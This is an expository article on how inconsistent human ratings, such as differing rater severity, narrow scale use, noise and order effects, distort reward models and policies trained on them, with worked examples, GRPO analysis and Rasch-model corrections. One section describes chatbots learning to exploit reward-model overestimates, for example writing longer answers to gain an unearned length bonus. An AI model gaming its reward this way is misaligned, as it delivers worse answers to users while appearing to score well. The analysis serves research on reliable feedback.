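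*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found far closer agreement than the other studies here, among nine people who rated 300 answers by language models. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.967, and the absolute ICC of the nine-person average was 0.996. By the formula for averaged ratings, a single rater's ICC must have been about 0.965. This is almost equal to the correlation, so the raters must have differed very little in severity. The close agreement may partly reflect large differences in quality between the answers, which raise both the correlation and the ICC.

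Raters can agree closely on scores that measure the wrong thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classified television programmes by how violent they were and focused strongly on getting raters to agree. They succeeded, but because detailed rules had replaced the viewers' own idea of violence, *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

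Raters can also agree closely on a badly built scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the ten questions that Kennedy and colleagues had put to people. The models agreed well on the question about violence (alpha = 0.758), but the estimated boundaries between its five possible answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mark a higher level on the scale.

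### When several scores are right

A rater may also think that several scores are correct for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and trace it to two sources. An item is ambiguous if the rater lacks context. Advice to keep a regular bedtime might deserve an 8 for an office worker and a 4 for a nurse on rotating shifts, and the rater doesn't know which of them asked. A criterion is vague if its definition is incomplete, as when the instructions don't say whether a helpful answer has to be short.

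Most rating tasks force the rater to pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. They prove that forced choices are generally not enough to recover the response sets. Suppose half the raters call an answer toxic and half do not. Each rater might be sure of their verdict, or all of them might think both verdicts are reasonable and pick one at random. The forced choices look the same in both cases, and in every mixture of the two. Raters' choices are enough to recover the response sets only if the instructions cover every case where a rater finds more than one option reasonable, for instance with a "maybe" option for answers that fit both verdicts.

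The same idea offers another explanation for the robot scores. A rater who finds four neighbouring numbers equally suitable for each clip, and picks one of them at random, would repeat the exact number 25% of the time and come within one point 62.5% of the time. The study found 25.2% and 58.2%. This rater would come within two points 87.5% of the time, well above the actual 77.7%, so some people must have made bigger changes. But much of the apparent unreliability could come from people whose opinion is stable but fits several numbers equally well.

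Guerdan and colleagues also tested how much this matters when developers choose an AI judge to replace human raters. Across 11 rating tasks and eight language models, the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices performed up to 30% worse at the job it was chosen for than a judge chosen with response sets. Because the datasets contained only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who picked one option would also have accepted another. They tried a range of values that they had observed in the models. The experiments therefore show that indeterminacy can mislead developers, but not how common indeterminacy is among human raters. The method also works only for scales with separate options, not continuous sliders.

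### Disagreement as noise or as signal

Developers often combine several ratings into one and treat the result as the truth. Kraus and Kroll argue that whether this is right depends on the task. They define noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, and count disagreement as signal when it comes from people's own beliefs and experiences. They adopt a scale with three kinds of task:

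- Manifest content can be observed directly, such as how often a name occurs in a document. Disagreement here is error.
- Latent pattern content can be defined well in instructions but leaves some doubtful cases, such as an unclear object in a photograph.
- Latent projective content requires raters to draw on their own background, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement here is partly information about the raters and the people they resemble.

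Kraus and Kroll add that even the most subjective tasks contain some noise, so keeping every label is no better than discarding every minority view. An overall score for a chatbot's answer mixes all three kinds of judgement, which makes it especially hard to place on their scale. Judging whether the answer gives the right dose of a medicine is close to manifest, while judging whether it sounds patronising is projective. Scoring correctness and tone separately would at least let a developer treat the two differently.

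Kennedy and colleagues question whether equal scores should be the goal. If two raters differ greatly in severity, they should give the same comment different scores, and identical scores would be a sign that something is wrong. It matters more that each rater is consistent, because a stable severity can be estimated and adjusted for. Kennedy and colleagues also warn that several raters can agree on the same biased judgement.

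Having raters score the same answers twice can separate noise from stable disagreement. Suppose two raters' scores have an average squared gap of 5, and one rater scores 1 point lower on average. This difference in severity accounts for 1 of the 5. If each rater scores the answers again, and the average squared gap between a rater's own two scores is 2, noise accounts for another 2. The remaining 2 come from stable differences in how the raters judge particular answers.

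Those last 2 points could arise because the raters use different ranges of the scale, read the instructions differently or hold different values. If one rater's scores are a stretched version of the other's, the difference in range explains the 2 points. To tell the other two causes apart, someone has to ask the raters for their reasons. Matching scores require the same check, because two people may both give the sleep answer a 5, one because it is too long and the other because it doesn't explain its advice.

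## What rating errors do to a reward model

A reward model is trained on the question, the answer and the score. The data don't include who the rater was, what they had read just before, or why they chose that score, so training can't directly separate the quality of an answer from rating error. The effect of rating errors depends mostly on whether they correlate with features of the text.

### What regression learns

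For a given question $x$ and answer $y$, the expected squared error of a prediction $r$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-s)^2\mid x,y\bigr]=\bigl(r-\mathbb{E}[s\mid x,y]\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(s\mid x,y)$$

Training can reduce only the first part, which reaches zero when the model predicts the average score for such an answer. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the four-part model of the score therefore gives this reward:

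$$r^*(x,y)=\mathbb{E}[a_r\mid x,y]+\mathbb{E}[b_r\mid x,y]\,q(x,y)+\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid x,y]+\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x,y]$$

If developers assign answers to raters at random, and each rater gets a separate random order, the averages of $a_r$, $b_r$ and $c_t$ are about the same for every answer. The reward is then a constant plus a multiple of quality, so it ranks all answers correctly even though almost every individual score was wrong.

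Independent noise averages to zero, so its main effect is to increase the number of ratings a developer needs. Suppose answers with a worked example are half a point better than those without. To measure this difference with a standard error of a quarter of a point, a developer needs 32 ratings of each kind of answer if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 128 if it has a standard deviation of 2. With fewer ratings, the model may learn chance patterns in the sample, such as a run of high scores for answers that happened to have bullet points.

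Noise also causes bias at the ends of the scale. If a rater's error is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability and the scale stops at 10, an answer of quality 10 gets recorded scores of 9, 10 and 10, which average 9.67. An answer of quality 8 still averages 8, so the gap between the two shrinks from 2 points to 1.67, and collecting more ratings does not correct this.

### How a bonus for length arises

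Suppose long and short answers are equally good, with an average quality of 6. A lenient rater scores everything one point too high, and a strict rater one point too low. The lenient rater scores most of the long answers, perhaps because this person joined after the chatbot had started to write more.

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share scored by the lenient rater | 80% | 20% |
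| Average offset | 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Average score | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The reward model learns a bonus of 1.2 points for length, although neither rater prefers long answers. The bonus equals the difference between the two shares times the difference between the two offsets, $(0.8-0.2)\times 2$. A short answer of quality 7 gets a reward of 6.4 and a long one of quality 6 gets 6.6, so the model ranks the worse answer higher. Ten times as many ratings from the same two people would make the estimate of the bonus more precise but would not remove it.

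Other rating errors affect the reward model in the same way. If a rater who uses a narrow range of scores rates most of the programming answers, the model learns that good and bad code differ little. If one chatbot's answers usually follow a weak chatbot's answers in the queue, raters score them higher by contrast, and the model learns to give that chatbot's style a higher reward.

One protection is to have the same people score a long and a short answer to the same question. Both answers then carry the same offsets, so a model that added a bonus for length would mispredict the difference between their scores. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA's raters scored two answers to each question one after the other, on a 0-to-4 scale. The correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness score was 0.08, compared with 0.20 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset.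 A low correlation doesn't prove that the scores have no length bias, since a bias towards long answers could cancel out the effect of their lower quality.

Pairwise choices can also contain this kind of error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues on theoretical grounds that a change in raters' states is especially likely to affect the reward if it pushes judgements in one direction, affects one class of questions, and is shared by raters who work under similar conditions. As an invented example, suppose 60% of rested raters choose a soothing answer over a blunt one. The best-fitting reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model is then $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. If tiredness raises the share to 70%, the gap becomes 0.85.

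### Which errors survive policy training

Developers usually train a language model's policy, its probability of giving each possible answer to a question, to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model's behaviour before this training:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

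The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two policies differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. An extra unit of probability on answer $y$ adds $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta$, so this quantity must be equal for all answers. Solving for $\pi$ gives the standard result, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, use as their baseline:

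$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now write the learned reward as $r=A(x)+B\,q+h$, where $A(x)$ is an offset shared by all answers to a question, $B$ is a stretch of the scale, and $h$ is an error tied to some feature of the answer, such as length. The ratio between the probabilities of two answers is then

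$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{B\,(q_1-q_2)+h_1-h_2}{\beta}\right)$$

The offset $A(x)$ cancels. A stretch of 2 has the same effect on the quality term as halving $\beta$. The error $h$ remains whenever the two answers differ in the feature.

Suppose a chatbot can give either a short answer of quality 7 or a long one of quality 6. The reference policy is equally likely to give either answer, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

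| Error | Reward, short answer | Reward, long answer | Final probability of the short, better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 88% |
| Both scores 2 points too high | 9 | 8 | 88% |
| Distances from 5 doubled | 9 | 7 | 98% |
| Distances from 5 halved | 6 | 5.5 | 73% |
| Length bonus of 1.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 40% |

The errors in the middle three rows at most change how strongly the chatbot favours the better answer, but the length bonus makes it favour the worse one.

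A uniform stretch of the rating scale matters little in practice, because developers try several values of $\beta$ anyway. A stretch that varies between topics is harder to remove. If raters of medical questions stay between 6 and 8 while raters of travel questions use the whole scale, a single $\beta$ will be too strong for medicine or too weak for travel. The two topics also share the chatbot's weights, so the travel questions have more influence on training.

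The offset also cancels only at the final optimum. Wang and colleagues say that training is harder because Bradley-Terry rewards are comparable only between answers to the same question. In one of their training runs, they subtracted a single mean from all rewards and divided by a single standard deviation. This leaves differences between questions in place, so an answer to a leniently scored question can look good until the algorithm has learned the typical reward for that question. The offset therefore adds noise to training but doesn't change which answer is best.

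### What group normalisation removes

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) handles offsets more directly. The chatbot writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and the algorithm converts their rewards into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Subtracting the mean removes any offset the answers share, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shared scaling. The medical and travel questions now have equal influence. But a bonus for length remains if the answers in the group differ in length.

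Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information about how much the answers differ. Rewards of 4, 7, 7 and 10 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1 give exactly the same advantages, even if the differences of a tenth of a point are only error. In a group of two, as Vojnovic and Yun note, the better-scoring answer always gets +1 and the other −1, which removes the cardinal information that distinguished ratings from choices.

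Vojnovic and Yun also worked out the final policy GRPO produces if training runs until the policy stops changing. Their analysis ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each update. With two possible answers and very large groups, the answer with the higher reward gets a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however small its lead. At $\beta=0.04$, the default in a widely used training library, that minimum is 99.8%. Under the exponential formula, the same $\beta$ and a lead of 0.02 points would give only 62%. A tiny rating error that reverses the order of two answers can therefore almost completely determine which one the chatbot gives.

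Vojnovic and Yun discuss a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing. This removes the offset but keeps the sizes of the differences, including any distortion of the scale.

Experiments suggest that feedback errors still affect the policy after GRPO. *CleanRM* (2026) compares policies trained with GRPO on different reward models, all fitted to the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. With an ordinary reward model, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests. It scored 0.705 and 0.727 with two existing methods that correct the reward model for noisy feedback. If group normalisation had removed the damage, these corrections would have made little difference.

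### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

An answer can earn a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. Choosing answers by their reward selects for both. Suppose a chatbot writes ten answers, all of quality 7, and the errors in their rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The highest of the ten rewards will average 7.77. With a hundred such answers, it will average 8.25, but the chosen answer's quality will still be 7.

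If quality varies too, and is normally distributed and independent of the error, then error accounts for the following share of the winner's expected lead over the average answer:

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. With $\sigma_q=1$ and $\sigma_e=0.5$, error's share of the rating variance is 20%. Ratings with the same error become less useful if the chatbot improves and its answers become more alike. If $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.5, for example, the share rises to 50%.

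Reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's errors more than picking the best of ten answers does, because the chatbot can learn to produce whatever the reward model overestimates. An error on a single answer is hard to exploit this way, but if the reward model favours length, the chatbot can gain reward by writing longer answers to almost every question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect of exploiting such errors, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As training continued, the reward used for training kept rising, while the gold score eventually fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with choosing the best of many answers.

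*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning as

$$R(d)=d\,(k_1-k_2\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $R$ is the gold score and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{k_1/k_2-1}$. The score is back to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 2.7 times as far out.

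A penalty on the distance doesn't by itself make the reward more accurate. In the 2022 experiments, it raised the training reward that a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The 2024 work studied methods that train a chatbot on choices without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models under tighter limits on the divergence, exaggerated simple features such as length more strongly. Correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, presumably because length was not the only feature to exploit.

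Collecting new ratings during training can catch such errors, but Casper and colleagues say it can also reinforce them. Features with overestimated rewards become more common in the new data, and features with underestimated rewards disappear. In the length example, the chatbot soon writes almost no short answers, so later raters rarely get to score one highly.

### Too little signal among good answers

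The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ gives most weight to the answers with the highest rewards. The trained chatbot therefore rarely gives poor answers, so errors among them do little harm. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces overoptimisation to the high-reward end, where a reward model can't reliably tell excellent answers from merely great ones.

Ratings often miss differences between answers. Coherence in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little room to separate one coherent answer from another. Helpfulness averaged only 2.87, but its five categories were still too coarse to capture some differences. When Wang and colleagues collected choices between the same answers, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

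Compressed scores cause trouble even if they keep every answer in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, the variance of the rewards for the answers that a policy is likely to give to one question. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]\Bigr)^{-1/3}$$

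where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start. If the average variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles.

One experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model instead of people to supply both the "true" reward and all the preferences. Training with a reward model that ranked every pair correctly raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. The perfectly accurate model gave likely answers almost the same reward, with a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but had variances from 0.314 to 0.630. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

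Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues also found that long training on an inaccurate reward model made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall. Developers could scale up compressed reward differences, as GRPO does, but this would scale up the errors by the same factor. If raters score a great answer and an excellent one 0.3 points apart, a length bonus of 1.2 points is four times the real difference, and scaling both doesn't change that ratio.

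### Experiments with simulated raters

Most experiments on imperfect scores use simulated raters because a program with access to the true reward can add exactly as much error as the researchers want.

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots with a scripted teacher that scored whole attempts from 0 to 10 in proportion to their true reward. They added normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.4 or 0.8 to the scores, then rounded them to the nearest half point. Kendall's rank correlation between the noisy and correct scores was about 0.8 at the lower noise level and 0.65 at the higher.

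Their method does not use regression. It converts the scores into pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model, but with a target below 100% for the better-scoring attempt:

$$\tilde\mu=1-\frac{1}{2\,(|s_i-s_j|+2)^2}$$

The target is 99% for scores five points apart and 92% for scores half a point apart. Liu and colleagues intend the target to approach 50% for similar scores, but their setting keeps it at or above 87.5%, so the method still treats small differences as fairly reliable.

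They compared this adaptive target with the ordinary target of 100% and with a target lowered by the same amount for every pair, on a running task (HalfCheetah) and a button-pressing task.

| Noise variance | Running | Button-pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Adaptive target best, slightly below training on perfect scores | Adaptive target best, slightly below training on perfect scores |
| 0.8 | No advantage over ordinary targets | Adaptive target best |

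The robots could learn from the simulated scores, but real raters may be much noisier. In one test, people scored the same 100 robot clips twice. If their errors were normally distributed, the differences between their two sets of scores imply a noise variance of roughly 1 to 2, which includes any shift in their standards between sessions. These clips lasted only three seconds, and a whole attempt may be easier to score. The simulated noise was independent of what the robot did, so the experiment didn't test errors that depend on a feature of the behaviour.

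In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback on ten tasks, mostly robot movement and driving. The six were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of descriptive feedback, which assign value to groups of similar situations instead of single clips. Each dataset had 10,000 clips of up to 50 time steps. For ratings, the researchers divided the range of true rewards into ten equal steps labelled 1 to 10, then fitted the reward model to these ratings by minimizing squared error.

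In simulations by Metz and colleagues, ratings were competitive with comparisons when there was no noise. They then added noise from a truncated normal distribution to the ratings and comparable noise to the other types of feedback. In the two running and walking tasks they show in detail, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward fell more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptive feedback. Noise therefore harmed simulated comparisons too, but it came from the same disturbed rewards as the noise in the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people make fewer errors when they compare.

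A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the trained robot performed. On the Ant task, the correlation was high but the robot did badly, while some reward models with a low correlation on the Humanoid task produced nearly expert behaviour. Moderate noise improved performance in some cases, especially with corrections. One likely reason for the mismatch is that correlation counts all clips equally, while a policy depends mainly on differences between the behaviours it is choosing among. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward model's overall correlation alone how much damage rating errors have done.

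### How HelpSteer2 got raters to agree

HelpSteer2 collected ratings from about 1,000 people in the United States. At least three of them scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2, two more people scored the answer, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per answer, compared with one in the original HelpSteer.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

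| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The changes included clearer rules for borderline cases, at least two human reviews of each rating, and the removal of raters who consistently disagreed with others. When an answer had more than three ratings, Wang and colleagues kept the three that agreed most. They then dropped about 10% of the remaining samples because the helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2. In total, they and the company that supplied the raters discarded about half of the ratings. The final dataset has 21,362 answers to 10,681 questions.

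Some of the rise in agreement therefore comes from selection. If five people score an answer 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, the three closest scores are 3, 3 and 4. Dropping the other two raises the mean from 2.2 to 3.3. This improves the data if the low scores were careless, but makes it worse if those two raters noticed a factual error that the other three missed. Agreement on coherence is low partly because the scores span a narrow range, since kappa tends to fall when nearly all answers deserve the same rating.

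A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, whose ratings were filtered, and 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 also had different questions, and its answers came from stronger chatbots, so the improvement can't all be attributed to cleaner ratings.

Training a chatbot against this reward model had mixed results. Proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the chatbot's score on MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades answers out of 10, from 7.96 to 8.13. But it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of distinguishing true statements from false ones, from 60% to 56%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training questions included too few multiple-choice ones like those in TruthfulQA. Another training method that used the same reward model raised accuracy to 63%, so errors in the ratings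 alone don't explain the fall.

### A test with uncorrected human ratings

In 2026, Kharyal and colleagues tested robot learning from human ratings without filtering out disagreement. Eight people each rated 100 clips in one or both of two simulated tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and a one-legged robot hopping. The raters chose how many rating categories to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some used a category only once. The raters also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, which the simulated raters in the same project did only at the border between two categories.

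Kharyal and colleagues compared their method for learning from these ratings, R4, with an older one from *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The older method pulls the predicted reward of every clip towards the middle of its category, while R4 uses only the order of the categories. Robots trained with R4 learned significantly faster and reached higher rewards in both tasks, and did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

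This is encouraging evidence that a reward model can tolerate one person's uneven and inconsistent scale. But Kharyal and colleagues trained separate reward models for each participant, so a lenient rater's scores never mixed with a strict rater's. Differences between raters therefore could not have produced a length bonus like the one in the earlier example.

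## Correcting scores before or during training

Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each rater. A developer who wants a single reward model from many raters has to make their scores comparable first. Most ways of doing this need a record of who gave each score, because otherwise a strict rater's 5 looks the same as a generous rater's 5.

### Z-scoring

The simplest correction needs only the scores and the raters' identities. Z-scoring subtracts a rater's mean score $\bar s_r$ and divides by that rater's standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}_r$:

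$$z=\frac{s-\bar s_r}{\mathrm{sd}_r}$$

Raters A and B from the earlier example ranked four answers in the same order but gave them different scores. Rater A's scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.24, while Rater B's have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, raw | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Rater B, raw | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
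| Either rater, z-scored | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The correction removes Rater B's severity and the narrow range. Rater B's 6 for answer 4 now correctly ranks above Rater A's 7 for answer 3.

Suppose Raters C and D have exactly the same standards. Rater C scores four answers from an old chatbot as 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Rater D scores four answers from its improved successor as 6, 7, 8 and 9. All eight scores are correct, but z-scoring turns both sets into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which erases the four-point improvement. Rater C's 5 becomes 1.34 and Rater D's 6 becomes −1.34, so a reward model trained on these numbers learns to prefer the worse answer.

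The model of the score explains both results. Without order effects and noise, a rater's score is $a_r+b_r\,q$, the rater's mean is $a_r+b_r\,\bar q_r$, and the rater's standard deviation is $b_r\,\sigma_r$. Here $\bar q_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the quality of the answers this rater saw. Then

$$z=\frac{(a_r+b_r\,q)-(a_r+b_r\,\bar q_r)}{b_r\,\sigma_r}=\frac{q-\bar q_r}{\sigma_r}$$

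Z-scoring each rater's scores removes the rater's offset and scale, but it makes the corrected scores depend on the mean and spread of quality in the rater's batch. It is therefore safe only if all raters get batches of similar quality. Random assignment achieves this for people who rate many answers. If answer quality has a standard deviation of 2, the mean quality of a random batch has a standard deviation of 0.2 for 100 answers and 0.63 for ten, so the scores of someone who quits after ten answers are hard to correct.

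Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, simulated an annual translation competition that ranked systems by standardised scores, and found that very good or very bad systems in the pool could change how the others ranked. *ELQA* (2022), which used z-scores to compare answers to questions about English, notes that z-scores don't account for which answers belong to the same question, so they don't directly measure how a rater ranked the answers to any one question.

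In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested whether z-scoring makes results more repeatable. Three professional translators checked each document in the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese translation systems. The researchers then drew many smaller studies from these data and counted how often a second study preserved the direction of every significant difference in the first. They recommend z-scoring only weakly, because it helped most in badly designed studies, such as those in which a lenient rater might score most of one system's translations.

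They strongly recommend giving every system's translation of a document to the same rater, so that nobody has to estimate the offset. The translators marked errors, which a formula turned into numbers, so these benefits may be larger or smaller when people give scores directly.

A developer can also have every rater score a few shared answers and calculate each person's mean and standard deviation from those alone. Raters C and D would give the shared answers the same scores, so the correction would leave their other scores four points apart. The organisers of the 2022 translation competition collected such shared items, and *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* uses them to study how people use a scale from 0 to 100. Small features of the interface influenced the scores, so the shared items should look exactly like the others.

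None of these versions removes order effects. Addressing those requires showing each rater the answers in a separate random order. The versions also treat a rater's standards as fixed. A developer could allow for drift by z-scoring each session separately, but every session would then need a comparable batch of answers.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testers have long had the same problem with essays, which different examiners mark with different severity. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

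$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

$P_{nijk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ puts answer $n$ in category $k$ on criterion $i$, and $P_{nij(k-1)}$ is the probability of the category just below. The logarithm of their ratio depends on four things:

- $\theta_n$, the quality of the answer.
- $\delta_i$, the difficulty of the criterion. It is harder to score well on some criteria than on others.
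- $\rho_j$, the severity of the rater.
- $\tau_{jk}$, the threshold between the two categories for this rater.

The developer can find the values that best fit all the ratings together, then train the reward model on the estimates of $\theta_n$ instead of the raw scores.

Suppose raters call answers poor (1), fair (2) or good (3). An answer has quality 1, the criterion has difficulty 0, and the thresholds are −1 between poor and fair and +1 between fair and good. For a lenient rater with severity −1, the log-odds are $1-0+1+1=3$ for fair over poor and $1-0+1-1=1$ for good over fair, so the probabilities of poor, fair and good are in the ratio $1:e^3:e^4$. For a severe rater with severity +1, the log-odds are 1 and −1, and the ratio is $1:e:1$.

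| Rater | Poor | Fair | Good | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, $\rho=-1$ | 1% | 27% | 72% | 2.7 |
| Severe, $\rho=+1$ | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.0 |

The model can also estimate quality from the scores. If a group of similar answers averages 2.0 with the severe rater, their estimated quality is 1. The same average from the lenient rater gives an estimate of −1.

Unlike z-scoring, the Rasch model doesn't require equal steps between categories, because its thresholds can lie anywhere. Widely spaced thresholds can also show that a rater crowds scores into the middle. If an answer's quality equals the rater's severity, its chance of getting a "fair" is 58% with thresholds at −1 and +1, but 91% with thresholds at −3 and +3.

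Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested a related model that also has thresholds and allows for differences between raters. In their simulations, it was always more likely to detect a real difference between two text generators than a model that treated the categories as equally spaced numbers. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the simpler model with 100. The simulation favoured the threshold model to some extent, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the data with a model of the same kind, although they based its settings on real ratings.

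### Why raters must share items

Adding the same number to the quality of some answers and to the severity of the people who rated them leaves the Rasch equation unchanged:

$$(\theta_n+c)-(\rho_j+c)=\theta_n-\rho_j$$

If Raters C and D never score the same answer, you can't tell whether D's scores are four points higher because D saw better answers or because D is more lenient. If they both score a few of the same answers, the model can estimate the difference in severity from those scores and correct the rest for it. If C shares answers with E, and E with D, the model can still compare C and D through E, though with more error.

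Before collecting ratings, the developer has to plan which answers more than one person will score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, which is expensive. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item when the budget is fixed and the aim is to rank systems, because this covers more items. A compromise is to have several people score a small share of the answers, as long as those shared answers connect all the raters.

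Even with enough overlap, the standard model assumes that a rater is equally strict about everything and stays that way. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises earlier models for assuming that a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order of the items, and many of them for assuming that it is the same for every person or thing being rated. If a rater dislikes only blunt answers, a model with a single severity term will estimate that the rater is stricter in general and leave most of the bias against blunt answers in place. The standard model also assumes, like the four-part model of the score, that everyone is rating the same quality.

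*VetScore* (2026) already applies the method to AI output. It combines raters' scores for how harmful each claim in a veterinary answer could be, and treats a rater's severity as their sensitivity to harm.

### Correcting OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI had published with its research on summarising text. The data contain 6,312 sets of ratings, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article. Agreement between raters was modest, with weighted kappas from 0.31 to 0.50, partly because many raters gave mostly 7s.

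Most of the 15 raters had a severity near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also stayed near the middle of the scale for many of the sources. Individual raters' estimated severity varied from source to source, though some of these estimates were based on few ratings.

The correction changed which models ranked highest. By raw averages, T5, which had learned from example summaries, ranked first among the trained models, followed by another model trained on examples and then one trained with human feedback. After correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored the new top-ranked model.

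This explanation is not fully convincing. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. The corrected ranking may partly reflect the researchers' decision to fit the model to each source separately, which they did because they could not estimate a joint model with source as an extra term. Estimates from separate fits are comparable only if they share a zero point. Correcting for raters also did not produce all of the change, since a simpler model without rater terms had already moved the best human-feedback model from third place to second.

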